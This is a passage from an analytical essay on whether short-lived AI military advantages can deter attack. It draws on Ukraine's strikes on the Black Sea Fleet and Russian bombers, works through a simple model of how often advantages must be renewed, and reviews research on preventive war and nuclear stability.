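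With an AI model, a government can demonstrate its ability to attack without revealing which flaws it would exploit. This is harder with an individual cyberweapon. For example, AISI's published results for Mythos Preview showed that the model could carry out a long attack on a test network, but did not reveal any flaw in a real Chinese or Russian network. A government could publish similar results for a military model and keep its list of targets secret. An opponent could respond by improving its security in general, but that takes much longer than patching one known flaw.

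A state also loses less by revealing an advantage if rivals will soon copy it. Suppose a secret flaw in an opponent's system would remain useful for 12 months, but the opponent would repair it within a month of learning about it. Revealing the flaw would shorten the advantage by 11 months. If a rival will match a new model in 3 months anyway, and would find a defence in 2 months if it knew what the model could do, revealing the model would shorten the advantage by only a month.

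But publicity has helped Russia adapt during the war in Ukraine. The Lowy Institute article reports that Russian forces studied social media videos of Ukrainian interceptor drones and quickly responded by flying their own drones higher, repainting them and making them dodge. Lonergan also doubts that governments can demonstrate AI capabilities convincingly, because outsiders can't easily examine the models and armed forces have reasons to hide them. A high score on a test range is therefore good evidence of a model's capability but weaker evidence that an army can use it in a crisis.

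### Brief advantages with lasting effects

A military whose advantage lasts only weeks might still use it to destroy something that takes the enemy years to replace. Ukraine's campaign against the Russian Black Sea Fleet is often cited as an example. Ukraine, which has no comparable fleet, attacked with missiles and uncrewed boats carrying explosives.

| Date | Target | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
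| 14 April 2022 | Cruiser *Moskva*, the fleet's flagship | Anti-ship missiles | Sunk |
| 29 October 2022 | Ships at Sevastopol | Naval and aerial drones | At least one minesweeper damaged |
| 4 August 2023 | Landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, near Novorossiysk | Naval drone | Badly damaged |
| 13 September 2023 | Submarine *Rostov-on-Don* and landing ship *Minsk*, at Sevastopol | Cruise missiles | Both badly damaged |
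| 1 February 2024 | Missile corvette *Ivanovets* | Naval drones | Sunk |
| 14 February 2024 | Landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* | Naval drones | Sunk |
| 5 March 2024 | Patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* | Naval drones | Sunk |

By early 2024, Ukraine claimed to have disabled about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Turkey had closed its straits to most Russian warships in 2022, so Russia could not bring in replacements from its other fleets.

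Horowitz and colleagues write that Russia moved its Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to reduce its exposure to naval drones. Ukraine later struck ships at Novorossiysk too, hundreds of nautical miles from territory it held. The pressure has limited the fleet's options for firing cruise missiles at Ukraine and made it easier for Ukraine to export grain. But missiles sank the *Moskva*, not a naval drone as Horowitz and colleagues say. Missiles probably also explain much of the move from Sevastopol, since Russia had withdrawn many of its ships by early October 2023, weeks after cruise missiles hit the port and four months before naval drones sank the *Ivanovets*.

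Whether this is deterrence depends on the definition. In Schelling's usage, deterrence has failed once fighting starts, and Ukraine did not deter the invasion. Lonergan notes that Russian strategists think deterrence continues during a war. By that standard, the evidence of deterrence by denial is that the surviving ships stay away from Ukraine's coast, not that others were sunk. In July 2023, Russia left an agreement that protected Ukrainian grain shipments. Ukraine opened its own shipping route the next month, and the Russian fleet did not close it.

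However, the advantage was not really brief, partly because Ukraine kept changing its naval drones. In 2025 it used versions armed with anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down Russian fighters, and in 2026 it introduced one that could launch aerial drones against radars on shore. Much of the lasting effect came from these new versions and from how hard the lost ships were to replace.

The strike on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 is a better example of a brief advantage. Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing, secretly moved 117 small drones into Russia, and launched them from trucks near several air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia no longer builds some of the bomber types that Ukraine destroyed, so the losses may be permanent.

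That strike caused lasting damage but apparently did little to deter Russia. Ukraine had hidden the capability until the strike, so Russia could not have taken it into account beforehand. Less than a week later, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles in one night. Fear of a second strike might restrain Russia in some other way, but Russia can guard against that method by searching trucks and dispersing or sheltering its aircraft.

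A brief advantage can deter by threatening lasting losses, but only if the opponent knows about it in advance and expects the defender to still have it on the day of the attack.

### Deterring by producing new advantages

The defender could try to have a new advantage ready whenever an old one expires. If it did this reliably, the opponent would gain little by waiting for any one advantage to expire.

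The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any country. Suppose that each advantage lasts W months and a new one comes every T months on average. If they come at regular intervals, the share of time during which the defender has at least one is

share = min(1, W / T)

If they come at random, the defender is without one whenever none has arrived in the previous W months. The chance of that is e^(−W/T), which gives

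share = 1 − e^(−W/T)

| Each advantage lasts | A new one comes every | Share of time, regular | Share of time, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 75% | 53% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 100% | 63% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 100% | 78% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 100% | 95% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 100% | 95% |

If advantages arrive at random, each must last about three times the average interval between arrivals for the defender to have one 95 per cent of the time (W/T = ln 20 ≈ 3). The defender could produce an advantage every month on average that lasts three months, or one every four months that lasts a year.

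Because the opponent chooses when to attack, the share alone does not determine whether it will. If it can see the gaps, it can wait for one. With W at 3 and T at 4, regular arrivals leave a one-month gap every four months. Random arrivals leave a gap about once every eight and a half months, but these gaps average four months, which may be long enough for a short war. Regular gaps are easier to plan for, however, because the opponent knows when the next one will come.

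If the opponent can't see the gaps, it has to average over them. In the earlier example, its chance of success was 35 per cent against a defender with an advantage and 70 per cent otherwise. If the defender has an advantage for a share s of the time, the opponent's expected gain from attacking is

100 × (0.70 − 0.35s) − 40 = 30 − 35s

The attacker expects to gain 11.5 if the share is 53 per cent and 3.75 if it is 75 per cent, so it attacks in both cases. Attacking becomes unattractive only when the share exceeds about 86 per cent. With random arrivals, the share reaches that level when W/T is about 2. If each advantage lasts three months, a new one must therefore arrive every six weeks on average.

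In practice, a defender can't count on each new advantage to replace the last. If the enemy has just learned to jam the defender's drones, a better model for finding software flaws does little to stop an invasion fleet. Several advantages may also depend on the same data centres or satellites, so one countermeasure could end them all. Even if a better commercial model comes out every four months, new military advantages may arrive more slowly, because the armed forces have to field each one.

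On the other hand, a defender that expects a replacement soon has less reason to hide its current capability. Green and Long found that governments are more willing to reveal capabilities that are not unique. A steady supply of new capabilities should have a similar effect, because losing any one of them would do less harm.

Rivals also have to see that an advantage is being renewed for the renewal to deter them. Public model releases are easy to count, and independent testers publish many of their results, but military use is much harder to see. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which had visible indicators such as missile counts. Much of the progress in AI lies in data, private code and closed computing clusters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even expert assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise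 and often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about how AI changes the balance of power.

Even an opponent with good intelligence would see too few cases to estimate the rate well. If it saw four new advantages in 16 months, each lasting three months, its best estimate of T, the average interval between them, would be four months. But if advantages arrive at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for T runs from about 1.6 to 15 months, so the share of time with an advantage could plausibly be anything from about 18 to 85 per cent. An opponent that wants to attack could easily convince itself of the lower figure.

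Governments can show how quickly they renew their advantages through exercises and selective disclosure, but war provides the most convincing evidence. Russia has seen Ukraine repeatedly improve its naval drones and has good reason to expect more improvements. A country at peace has no such record. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* finds that governments may reveal secret capabilities in a crisis to avoid using force, to make brinkmanship less risky or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A well-timed disclosure could deter an attack in one crisis, but it wouldn't prove that the government will have a new advantage ready for the next.

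### Whether a lead in AI makes war less likely

The defender's advantage could provoke an attack, not just fail to deter one. A shrinking lead can tempt the leader to strike while it is still ahead, and a widening lead can tempt the follower to strike before it falls further behind.

Research on AI leads has focused on the lagging country's temptation to take preventive action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals could take such action against a country pursuing an AI system powerful enough to dominate all others. It recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these precedents show that the temptation is real, but not that governments usually act on it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that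 a rival might even accept the risk of nuclear war if it thought American AI threatened its existence as a sovereign state. One measure it considers, which would help reassure rivals, is writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against Amodei's goal of "robust military superiority". Rivals may go to war to prevent a decisive lead. If they could still deter the leader after it gained the lead, the lead would not be decisive, and the main reason for racing would disappear. This argument works against the hope of permanent dominance, but it is weaker against a more modest version of Amodei's position, because a defender can make a particular invasion much less likely to succeed without being able to dominate its opponent in general.

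A lead of a few months should provoke less fear than a lasting one, because a rival that expects to catch up soon has much less reason to start a war. A RAND study quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable benefit from being first. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a country's belief that it has time to respond can be stabilising. The danger grows if a small lead could suddenly become decisive, as it might if AI leads compound.

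A lead that lasts only months is a weak deterrent, but it also gives the follower little reason to attack before the leader achieves it. A large and durable lead would strengthen both the deterrent and the follower's incentive to attack early.

Even a brief AI lead might expose nuclear weapons that take decades to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020, the navy expects to complete it in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI made such submarines easy to find, their owner might take far longer to replace them than to match the AI model used to find them.

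Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, fears that a large lead could let a state disarm a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that such fears could also push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert, where they would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, calling the pursuit of dominance an unlikely gamble. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 600 warheads would still leave 30 for retaliation. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could create dangerous periods before the weaker side adapts.

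Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. He explains that an attacker who tracks a mobile missile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can move while the attacker passes on its position and the weapon is in flight. Finding submarines would require huge numbers of sensors and better batteries as well as better AI. He concludes that nuclear powers are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. Whether a conventional AI lead is safe therefore depends in large part on whether a nuclear-armed opponent has that confidence.

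Researchers also disagree about whether faster AI progress would be safer. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long, unclear approach to very powerful AI, when governments misjudge one another, and that faster, more visible progress could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects fast competition to lead to shortcuts and crises. Kreps's argument assumes that governments have a moderate view of one another's progress. That visibility would make deterrence by renewal more credible, but it would also help an opponent see when the defender has a gap.

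Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose relying less on the lead itself and deterring conflict partly by making the AI industry and the systems around it resilient enough to survive an attack. Hardened data centres and well-patched networks also lower an attacker's chance of success, and they do not become obsolete when a rival releases an equally good model. They do not threaten the rival as a growing offensive lead would, but they still need upkeep, as the slow repairs after Project Glasswing showed.
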